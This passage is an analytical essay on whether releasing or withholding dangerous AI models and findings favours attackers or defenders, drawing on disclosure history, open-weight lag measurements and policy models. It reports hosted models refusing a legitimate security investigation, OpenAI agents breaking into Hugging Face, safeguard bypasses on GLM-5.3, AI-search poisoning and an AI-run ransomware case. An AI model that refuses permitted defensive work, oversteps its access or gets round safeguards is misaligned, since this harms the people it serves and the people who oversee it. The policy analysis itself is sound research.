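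Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding vulnerabilities did not improve software enough to justify the drawbacks of disclosing them. In a theoretical paper from the same year, Arora and others concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best, and that a deadline could push software makers to deliver a patch in time.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes a similar division in practice. Security practitioners favoured full disclosure, while software makers and response centres preferred a private warning and time to prepare a patch before publication. So the security tradition gives good support for publishing a flaw once the software's maker has had a chance to fix it, but much less for releasing an attack tool immediately.

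Badly drawn restrictions can also hinder the people they are supposed to protect. In 2013, countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added software for breaking into computers to their list of controlled items. According to Happe and colleagues, critics objected that such rules hindered ordinary security work, including sharing information about flaws across borders and paying researchers who find them. The United States declined to implement the rule as first written, and the countries later narrowed it.

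### Grover and other AI research

In 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, to study what a propagandist might do with such a tool and to develop defences against it. They published the code, which the Brown students later adapted, with their research. They let researchers obtain the larger versions' weights by email and released those weights to everyone several months later.

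Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed Zellers for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They found that the reasons for releasing Grover were familiar from debates about software flaws: malicious groups could easily build their own model, defenders needed to understand the attack, and obscurity was no protection.

An experiment supported the argument that publication helps defenders. Zellers and colleagues found that the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself, which told them apart from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. A team with only a weaker model would have had a worse detector.

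Unlike a software patch, a detector does not repair anything. When the Grover team ran the model's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Training the detector on many new examples could restore its performance, but a propagandist could then filter again. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as one reason not to make detectors freely available. This complicates the argument that openness helps defenders by letting them build detectors.

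Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, gave two different arguments for openness. He first criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a language model the same year, he wrote that such models did carry dangers and that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse, as in information security. He may have changed his mind. Taken together, though, the two arguments support releasing a model whether it is harmless or dangerous, so its danger could never count against releasing it.

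Gokaslan, one of the students who copied GPT-2, pointed out in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw, while OpenAI waited several months. That month gives the software maker time to prepare a patch, but no patch existed for GPT-2's misuse, so the usual delay for software is a poor guide to how long OpenAI should have waited.

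Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the argument in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They studied ten AI search services, which read web pages and summarise them with citations. They posted articles about an invented concept on websites that these services often cite, and eight of the ten cited the material within seven days. They also paid a marketing service $14 to promote another invented topic. The marketing service published 13 posts, and one AI search service cited a post within an hour.

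Liu and colleagues defended publishing research that anyone could use to spread false information. They argued that companies already sell such manipulation, that defenders would gain more from the measurements than manipulators would, and that nobody could judge the size of the problem without these measurements. They reported their findings to all ten services, six of which acknowledged the report, and said they would not release the templates and tools that would make manipulation easier.

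Their first reason is strong because they had bought the service themselves. The second is plausible, but they did not test it. They suggested defences such as citing a wider range of sites and checking for bursts of new posts, but acknowledged that nobody had evaluated them. They also found it hard to tell paid promotion from ordinary posts.

Even so, this case is closer to a software flaw than Grover is, because ten companies can change their own search services without waiting for the public to learn new habits. Liu and colleagues also withheld part of their work, so their example only supports publishing a finding without its most usable tools.

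### The factors that decide the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a framework for judging when publication helps defenders more than attackers. It starts with counterfactual possession, the possibility that attackers would have the knowledge even if nobody published it. They might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Publication helps attackers less when this is more likely.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the possibility that another group might publish the same result, because every group could use it as an excuse to publish. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This reasoning works well for a conference or regulator that can influence many groups, but it is less convincing for one group acting alone if a rival is certain to publish next week.

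The next factor in the framework is whether attackers can absorb and apply the research. They have to come across and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment or additional knowledge. They can sometimes use defensive research in an attack, as when a detector's design helps someone avoid detection.

Defenders might also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. If a technology has one obvious misuse, a warning about it adds little. If a system has thousands of hidden weaknesses, news of one is valuable. Three further questions apply to defenders:

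- How many more people will work on a solution because of the publication? A famous flaw may attract hundreds of researchers, and an obscure one nobody.
- Is there an effective solution? Changing one line of code may be enough, but some weaknesses are part of how a system works, and some attacks would overwhelm any defence.
- How much does it cost to spread the solution? One company can repair its website for every visitor at once, while other solutions depend on millions of people acting separately.

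The greater the possible harm, the more the effect of publication matters, whichever side gains more. A flaw in Facebook would do more harm than the same flaw in a small website if attackers used it, and repairing it would do more good.

A case from 2003 shows why it matters how expensive a fix is to deploy. The security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that no simple measure short of giving up master keys would fully prevent this. Building owners could solve the problem, but only by replacing locks and losing a convenient system. Locksmiths accused Blaze of being irresponsible. Publishing a flaw usually leads to a cheap repair in computer security, the field Blaze came from, but not in locksmithing.

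### Attackers who can use a finding but not discover it

Publication helps moderately capable attackers most, because the least capable cannot apply the research and the most capable could have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers, of whom 900 could not use a technical paper, 90 could use it but not make its discovery themselves, and 10 could do both. Publishing the paper helps 90 of them. Publishing it with a simple tool that anyone can run helps 990. If the discovery is too difficult for any of the 1,000 to make, the paper alone helps 100.

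Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher should consider all potential wrongdoers, many of whom have far less skill and computing power than a government. This is a useful reply to the common argument that foreign governments can build their own models anyway, which they may well be able to do.

The effect also depends on which part of the work a developer publishes. A new scientific insight helps capable groups that could not quite have found it themselves, while code and weights mostly help groups with less skill or money. A developer can therefore publish an insight that defenders need without giving every potential attacker a finished model, although others may later use the insight to build tools that are easier to use.

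### A software flaw, a text generator and a virus

The table applies the framework to three examples: a flaw in widely used server software, a model that writes convincing news articles, and a method for producing a dangerous virus. The entries are rough judgements, based partly on Shevlane and Dafoe's comparisons.

| | Software flaw | Text generator | Virus-production method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Quite likely, since new flaws are easier to find than new science | Likely for governments, less so for small groups | Unlikely, except for expert laboratories |
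| Could they use it? | Easily if someone supplies an exploit | Easily with the weights, less easily with only a paper | Only with laboratory skills and materials |
| Who would work on a solution? | The maker and outside researchers | Online platforms and academics | Vaccine and drug researchers |
| Is there a good solution? | Usually a complete repair | Partial ones, such as detectors and account checks | For some viruses but not others |
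| How hard is it to spread? | Often easy, through automatic updates | Hard if people must change their habits | Hard if a whole population needs treatment |

Disclosing a software flaw helps defenders more than attackers because the maker can often prepare a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the problem completely. This reasoning still supports telling the maker before the public. If the flaw is in old equipment that nobody updates, disclosure helps attackers more, because it gives them a target and the owners cannot act on the warning.

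Whether publishing the text generator helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who the defenders are. Large online platforms probably have the staff and money to discover the technique themselves, so publication would help small propagandists more than it helps the platforms. If the main defenders are university researchers who cannot afford to train their own model, they gain more from release, as Zellers and his colleagues hoped. But even with a good detector, readers must decide what to trust, and they may begin to doubt true articles as well.

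The virus is the strongest case for withholding a finding. Someone who knows how to produce a virus does not necessarily know how to prevent or treat it. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine after decades of research. The Active Site trial suggests that few beginners could use such a finding on their own, but a single success could affect a great many people. Publication might be better if the finding also made an effective treatment possible within a reasonable time. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about nuclear weapons, noting that a blueprint for a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone design a better bunker.

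### Why AI may differ from software

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that the security benefits of openness are "likely weaker within AI than in computer security". They tentatively added that publishing AI research would harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. People have good reasons to recognise each other by voice, and a software update cannot change that habit.

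Detecting AI-generated content may be impractical even when the detector works. A telephone company that wanted to identify every artificial voice might have to monitor private calls, pay for a lot of computing and deal with false alarms about real people. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought AI researchers should not assume that a detector would make up for the harm of publishing a generator.

They did not try to weigh the benefits of publication beyond security, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so a finding could be worth publishing even if publication harms security on balance. Their framework also doesn't assign numbers to the factors or include a rule for combining them. Two people can therefore agree on every entry in the table above and still disagree about whether to publish, because one gives more weight to a small chance of catastrophe.

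The contrast between AI and software has also become less clear since 2020. Much of the current concern is about models that attack software, which defenders can patch. But while a patch removes the danger of publishing a single flaw, it does almost nothing about the danger of publishing a model that can look for more. Defenders can use the same model to search their own code, so which side benefits more depends on whether defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

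Happe and colleagues expect AI hacking agents to favour attackers in the short term, although they think the technology may eventually give more people access to good security testing. They stress that using or sharing an existing model costs very little, whereas setting up a biological laboratory costs a great deal. Much like Shevlane and Dafoe, they conclude that developers should withhold a tool if it lowers the barrier to attack significantly more than it helps defence.

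The evidence about actual misuse is mixed. Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly describe attackers using models to speed up familiar work, and only rarely to carry out new kinds of attack. In July 2026, however, researchers documented the first ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The case shows that this kind of misuse has happened, but one case does not show that attackers have gained an advantage over defenders.

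### Better defences instead of scarce tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think developers and governments rely too much on keeping AI tools scarce. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers try to do harm. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot tell whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, but an email provider can see whether the sender is suspicious, and a browser can block a fake login page.

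The broader approach, called resilience, holds that society should be able to prevent much of the harm from misuse and recover from the rest. Such defences work even if an attacker has built or stolen a model, and they also help against attackers who do not use AI. A policy that relies on keeping a tool scarce has neither advantage, and can leave people badly exposed if attackers get it anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe were right that social habits are hard to change, but a defence does not always have to change them. In the case of the fake chief executive, society cannot stop people from trusting familiar voices, but a company can require its staff to call back on a known number before sending money. This costs little, needs no detector and would also stop a talented human impersonator.

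A company can train its accountants to spot impersonation scams, but nobody can teach every grandparent who might get a call from someone who sounds like a grandchild in trouble. The burden of building resilience also falls largely on people who had no part in the decision to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe noted that security researchers like to say users should decide for themselves, but that this sounds much less empowering when users have no good options.

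Resilience is a weaker answer to harms that have no quick defence. Governments can invest in disease monitoring, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production, all of which would also help in natural epidemics. But these take years to build, and a new vaccine still takes time to develop, test and distribute after an outbreak begins. If a developer published a method for producing a dangerous virus today, later improvements would not protect people who had already been infected. The resilience argument therefore supports building defences now, but not publishing such methods before those defences are ready.

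Researchers can also combine the two approaches, as the Microsoft team did with its disguised proteins. Better screening of DNA orders would help even if someone else discovered the method, and limiting access to the data made the remaining weaknesses harder to exploit.

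## Whether withholding delays the right people

Critics often argue that withholding a model is futile because others will soon have the same capability. They say attackers will find an equivalent model elsewhere, while users who obey the law and the developer's terms go without. The argument depends on how soon equivalents arrive and whether attackers get them before defenders do. In computer security, there is fairly good evidence about the timing but much less about who gets them first.

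A substitute is another model or source good enough for the same task. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists several ways to get one: developing it independently, stealing or leaking the weights, buying access through intermediaries, using a competitor's or foreign release, and distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a better one). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry, which had tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, suspected its developer, Z.ai, of illegally distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the suspicion is right, a company can keep its weights secret and still lose much of its lead by selling access to its model.

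### How far open models lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones on an index of general ability. It put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months in May 2026. The May figure was equivalent to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models in computer security. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and building exploits. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also set the models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far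 in this attack as a closed model from November 2025. AISI trusts this longer test less because it has only a few such networks, and they have no active defenders.

The lag was six to ten months for the open models AISI tested from January to September 2025, so it has shortened on these tests. Price also matters, especially to attackers with little money. At advertised prices, one full run of the network attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $46 with GLM-5.2.

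AISI described the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Both critics and supporters of restrictions can therefore cite a lag of a few months, because a restriction will not keep a capability scarce for long but does give defenders roughly that much time to prepare.

AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match the jump in ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that models comparable to Mythos "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the researchers' figures for ExploitBench, the test of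 attacks on Chrome's V8 engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance.

On this test, an open model caught up about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Broader measurements show a longer lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a rival's free model as dangerous, but it also concedes much of the critics' case, because its statement means that the scarcity it created in April had largely ended by the autumn.

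These lags are measured between release dates, but not everyone who can download a model can run it. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot, published the weights eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors. A government could do that easily. A small criminal group or a small hospital would probably have to wait for a lighter version or pay someone else to run it.

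### When every developer says that others will publish

The futility argument assumes that nobody can change other developers' decisions. Shevlane and Dafoe would instead have a researcher set aside the chance that someone else will publish and ask which rule the whole field should follow (see the previous section).

Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous finding. Each can truthfully say that withholding it achieves nothing if another publishes. If all five act on this reasoning, the finding comes out, even if they would all have preferred a rule against publishing it. People reason the same way about building AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental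 task, because he believed it would happen without him.

Shevlane and Dafoe's reply does not cover theft or an attacker's own discoveries, since no publication rule would prevent those. It also does not specify who belongs to "the field". An agreement among American companies might have kept other American models closed in the summer of 2026, but it would not have bound Z.ai.

### Who gains from a release

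Commey's mathematical model distinguishes three groups that a restriction might delay. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can seek a substitute when a developer withholds an AI model. Defenders, such as software maintainers, can too, but they often have less money and fewer ways round the restriction. Opportunistic attackers have little chance of finding a substitute, so they become a threat mainly when a capable model is easy to get.

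Under a restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute. Commey assumes that their chance of getting one in the next week doesn't depend on how long they have already waited. Each group finds a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. In the paper's main example, the attackers' rate *λ*S is 0.95 and the defenders' rate *λ*D is 0.70, so attackers wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

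On these assumptions, a restriction gives attackers earlier access than defenders on average if and only if *λ*S is greater than *λ*D. With rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

The model also gives the effect of releasing the withheld model immediately. By time *t*, a group has found a substitute with probability 1 − exp(−*λt*), while release makes access certain. If access is worth *q* to that group, release adds

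*q* · exp(−*λt*)

to its expected capability at time *t*. With *q* = 1 and *t* = 1 year, this comes to 0.39 for the sophisticated attackers and 0.50 for the defenders. Defenders gain more because they are more likely to be still waiting.

Opportunistic attackers gain the most from release. Their rate is close to zero, so release adds almost 1, where 1 is the full value of the capability. This reflects Shevlane and Dafoe's point that many attackers have far fewer resources than a government.

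How much this matters depends on how much harm each group does. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when either kind of attacker has it. Release then adds 0.50 units of protection and 1.39 units of harm. If opportunistic attackers do only a tenth as much harm per unit, the harm falls to 0.49, almost equal to the protection. Nobody has measured the true figure. Commey lists the number of opportunistic attackers and the harm to expect from them among the quantities still missing.

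Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers only if the capability is about equally useful to both. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Release then adds 0.68 to the attackers' capability after a year and 0.61 to the defenders'.

Commey counts other developers' releases among the routes to a substitute, which Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out when choosing a rule. This choice can change the answer considerably. Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, of which 0.60 comes from other developers' releases. They then have a 61% chance of finding one within a year. If a rule stopped all such releases, the rate would fall to 0.35 and the chance to 30%. A company with no influence over its rivals should plan for 61%, while a body that can bind them should use 30%.

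Open releases also cast doubt on Commey's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available to both on the same day. If most substitutes are released this way, neither side gets the model much earlier, and the advantage goes to whoever can put it to use faster.

### Restrictions that hinder defenders

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents is the clearest example of a restriction hindering people it was not meant to stop. According to Commey, the company wanted AI agents to help reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models through their hosted services. The models refused requests containing real attack commands and exploit code, apparently because their safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face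 finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records away from outside companies.

The case is good evidence that safeguards can fail a legitimate user in an emergency. It does not show how often this happens, or how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. It also does not show that every defender needs open weights. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted services and having a vetted model ready to run privately. Commey suggests that developers could also offer identified responders an emergency mode, with detailed logs and a later review.

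Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. A critic of open release quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This objection is serious even if both have the same model, because a hospital has to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, while a gang loses little if an attack fails.

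A developer can also shorten defenders' wait without releasing the weights, by admitting more defenders to its service and processing their applications faster. If done carefully, this raises *λ*D much more than *λ*S. So where a restriction does give attackers an advantage, the developer can remedy this without opening the model to everyone.

### How much a head start is worth

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does, as under Project Glasswing. It gives them a real head start only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders complete this work at a rate *μ*, so that it takes them 1/*μ* years on average, and the window lasts *τ* years. In Commey's model, the chance that they finish in time is

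*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*S) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*S)*τ*)).

The fraction is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the window never closed. The rest of the formula is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

The table uses an average wait of 5.5 months for attackers, the middle of AISI's range of four to seven months.

| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Six-month window | Unlimited window |
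|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 62% | 65% |
| 12 months | 25% | 31% |

Extending the restriction indefinitely adds only three to six percentage points to the chance of success, while cutting the time it takes to install repairs from a year to three months more than doubles that chance. On these assumptions, a developer that wants to protect people should put more effort into helping them install repairs than into prolonging the restriction.

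The percentages are only an illustration, because the lag between two AI models is not the same as the time an attacker has to wait. An attacker might steal the withheld model within days, or need months after an open release to learn how to use it. The formula also gives attackers about a 17% chance of finding a substitute in the first month, which is too high if they are just waiting for an open model. If a substitute instead arrived exactly 5.5 months after the window opened, defenders who needed three months on average would finish first about 84% of the time, and those who needed a year would do so about 37% of the time.

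The records of actual windows contain little information about whether users received repairs. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing enabled defenders to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is substantial evidence that they used the time. But a known flaw still endangers users until they have the repair, and the total does not show how many users had repairs by the time GLM-5.3 came out.

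Attackers can also learn from security fixes, as the earlier tests of Mythos showed. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. They gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in Firefox. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal passwords.

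Anthropic's tests suggest that such work can cost even less. Kumari reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit by combining a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40. A programme that produces thousands of fixes may therefore also give attackers thousands of clues, unless the updates reach users quickly.

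Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to results, such as tested patches and coverage of widely used open-source software, rather than a fixed date. Governments have started to help with this work. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects and checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the government and infrastructure operators who need to act. The announcement gave no repair times, so it is too early to say whether the clearinghouse speeds up defenders.

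### Four policies and no general winner

Commey used a fuller version of the model to compare four policies:

- controlled access through the developer's service
- a defender-first window followed by public release
- open weights with safeguards built in
- open weights with almost no restrictions

The comparison includes the benefits of wide access, such as privacy and competition, and the drawback that published weights can't be recalled. Commey varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy did best in each. Widening the input ranges noticeably changed the results.

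| Policy | Share of wins, main ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access came out best only 7.7% of the time, so the choice of ranges can make it look like a poor policy or a strong one. The shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and Commey does not present them that way. The ranges illustrate competing effects and do not come from data.

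Controlled access won less often when attackers found substitutes faster, as the futility argument predicts. It won 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. Opportunistic misuse had a larger effect. Controlled access won 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least such misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Critics who focus on how soon a rival will catch up may therefore be neglecting the more important question of how many new attackers a release would create.

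Open weights with safeguards do well partly because Commey assumes that the safeguards deter a good deal of casual misuse, even though a skilled attacker can remove them. In the main example, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%. Recent tests make the 62% figure look optimistic for some models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. These results do not directly measure deterrence, because a safeguard that a careful tester can beat may still put off someone who gives up after one refusal. But they do weaken the case for open weights with safeguards, the policy that comes out best most often in the table.

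The argument that withholding is futile is strongest where an attacker already has an adequate substitute. A government that has built or stolen an equivalent model loses nothing when a company withholds its own, but the company's own country may lose a useful defence. Commey concludes that the restriction is then worthwhile only if the other misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. Withholding may still be justified where the attacker's substitute is inadequate for the task in question. A model that finds flaws well, for example, may be a poor substitute for one that can carry out a whole attack.

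### Review by governments before publication

If a restriction fails because other developers do not follow it, one response is to make it compulsory for all of them. Some researchers have proposed that governments review AI research before publication. The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. These proposals are meant mainly to stop AI from becoming more capable, so they would restrict much more than findings useful to criminals.

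Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead other countries in limiting the scale of AI training and restricting research that advances towards superintelligence. They argue that controlling computing power alone would not be enough, because better algorithms would let developers build stronger models with the same processors. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

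*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes review before publication among 28 ways governments could check compliance with such restrictions. Organisations and researchers doing high-risk work would submit their results to an official body, which might use automated tools to screen them. American law has precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of patent applications that affect national security.

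The reviewers would need a definition of what to stop, which Scher deliberately does not provide. Writing one would be hard even for a narrower scheme aimed at dual-use findings. The authorities would also need to know who must submit work. Scher considers tens of thousands of researchers a reasonable estimate, but the total would reach tens of millions if it included every software engineer and every employee of AI chip companies. Many computer scientists share code publicly as they write it, so those in restricted areas would have to change how they work long before they had a paper to submit.

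State reviewers can examine only the work people submit, so they would not discover a secret government project whose researchers do not intend to publish. To find unsubmitted work, governments would need other methods, such as rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors inside the main companies and automated checks of their code. State review has the same weakness that critics see in voluntary withholding, because it mainly restricts people who obey the rules.

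Small computing clusters are especially hard to police, and no known method can reliably find every cluster of fewer than eight high-end AI processors. Scher cites research that found developers could have made about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models on clusters that small. The draft agreement would require official monitoring only for groups of more than 16 such processors, so researchers could stay under the limit and still do some important work.

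A group doing restricted AI research in secret would have trouble putting the results to use. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments need data centres that are much harder to hide. Inspectors could check training runs in those data centres for unfamiliar methods. Criminal penalties would also discourage people from trying. Scher guesses that total effort on such research might fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative. Enforcement will become harder if AI systems take over most research, because a hidden group would then need processors but few human experts.

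Current national rules are far from such a system. American export controls may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. China regulates AI services offered to its public, but it cannot recall weights that people abroad have downloaded. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models. It reportedly does not yet cover open models, the substitutes that make withholding look futile.

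Some of the strongest doubts about state review come from the people proposing it. Scher warns that, without good safeguards, officials could use these powers for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that sensitive information could leak. A review office would itself attract spies, since it would hold the findings governments most wanted to keep secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up some of AI's benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian rule. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Someone worried mainly about fraud or ordinary hacking would have much less reason to accept them.

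Even well-meaning officials could write rules that obstruct harmless work, as critics said of the 2013 Wassenaar controls on hacking software. Those controls applied to a fairly specific kind of product, but a reviewer of AI research would often have to judge what other people might later do with an idea. Scher accepts that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

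## What open circulation of findings yields

A rule that withholds a finding also holds back the work others would have built on it. Economists have measured this loss in genetics, mouse research and wartime science, though apparently not yet in AI. Critics of withholding also argue that openness exposes errors, lets outsiders study a model's safety, gives poorer institutions good tools and makes it harder for a few companies to control those tools. The evidence is uneven, and nearly all of it concerns research in general rather than dangerous research.

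### Genes, mice and two world wars

The best evidence on follow-on research comes from the race to read the human genome. The public Human Genome Project put the genes it sequenced online within 24 hours. The company Celera, which published a rival draft in 2001, sold access to its data and required a licence for any commercial use until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Everyone knew these restrictions would end by 2003. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes under these restrictions with other genes sequenced in the same year.

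By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications linking them to a disease or other trait, while the others had 2.1. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had gone after medically important genes early and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore also followed the same genes before and after they became free. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free a year later. The amount scientists had written about a gene beforehand did not predict which group it fell into, so the timing was close to random. She estimated the loss of later research and products at roughly 20% to 30%.

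Scientists were soon publishing on the genes freed in 2003 at about the same rate as on the earlier group, but knowledge about the later group stayed about a year behind for as long as the data ran. If AI follows the same pattern, a nine-month delay loses about nine months of follow-on work. The loss may be greater for AI, because a gene is as interesting in 2009 as in 2002, while a language model can be out of date within a year, so a delay could use up most of the time in which anyone wants to study it.

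Celera's restriction was also mild. Academics could view the data free of charge and publish what they found, so complete secrecy might do more damage. But Williams did not try to determine whether the public lost overall. Celera may have entered the race because it expected to sell its data, and its entry may have sped up the public project. AI companies likewise pay for training because they can charge for the result. If they had to publish everything, they might produce less.

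Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied a change in the other direction. The chemical company DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice, and in the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that eased the restrictions on academics. The researchers compared papers about these mice with papers about other mice, before and after the agreements. According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that citations to the affected papers rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers about other mice.

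Much of the extra work came from new researchers and went in new directions. The supply of new engineered mice did not fall, even though weaker rights could have discouraged people from making them. The variety of research matters for AI because a developer that gives only chosen partners access to a model in effect also chooses which questions people use it to study.

In both cases the restriction was commercial and scientists could still read about the work, whereas the First World War cut scientists off from research abroad. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied the war and the subsequent boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies. They compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the scientists who had relied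 on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. Productivity fell about twice as much for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

That last result supports the critics' case, since a developer that withholds only its best work may be withholding much of what others need. But the war interrupted nearly all exchange between the two sides, harmless or not, and nobody in the AI dispute proposes a restriction that broad.

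American patent secrecy in the Second World War is a closer match. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) examined about 11,200 patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret. They were concentrated in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and officials lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross found that secrecy reduced later inventions building on this work and hindered its commercial use, though secrecy also appears to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

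Targeted secrecy had real drawbacks, but it seems to have worked. The government could impose it on every inventor in the country and had a natural date for lifting it, whereas an AI company acting alone has neither advantage.

These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its size. AI researchers can often rebuild a method in weeks, which reduces the loss from withholding it, but they also build on each other's work unusually fast, which increases that loss. I know of no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

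### Who gets to use a model

Most countries cannot train a leading AI model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres, and 30 of those had centres with the graphics processors AI needs. China and the United States together had nearly as many of these as the rest of the world combined. The United States alone had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's AI clusters.

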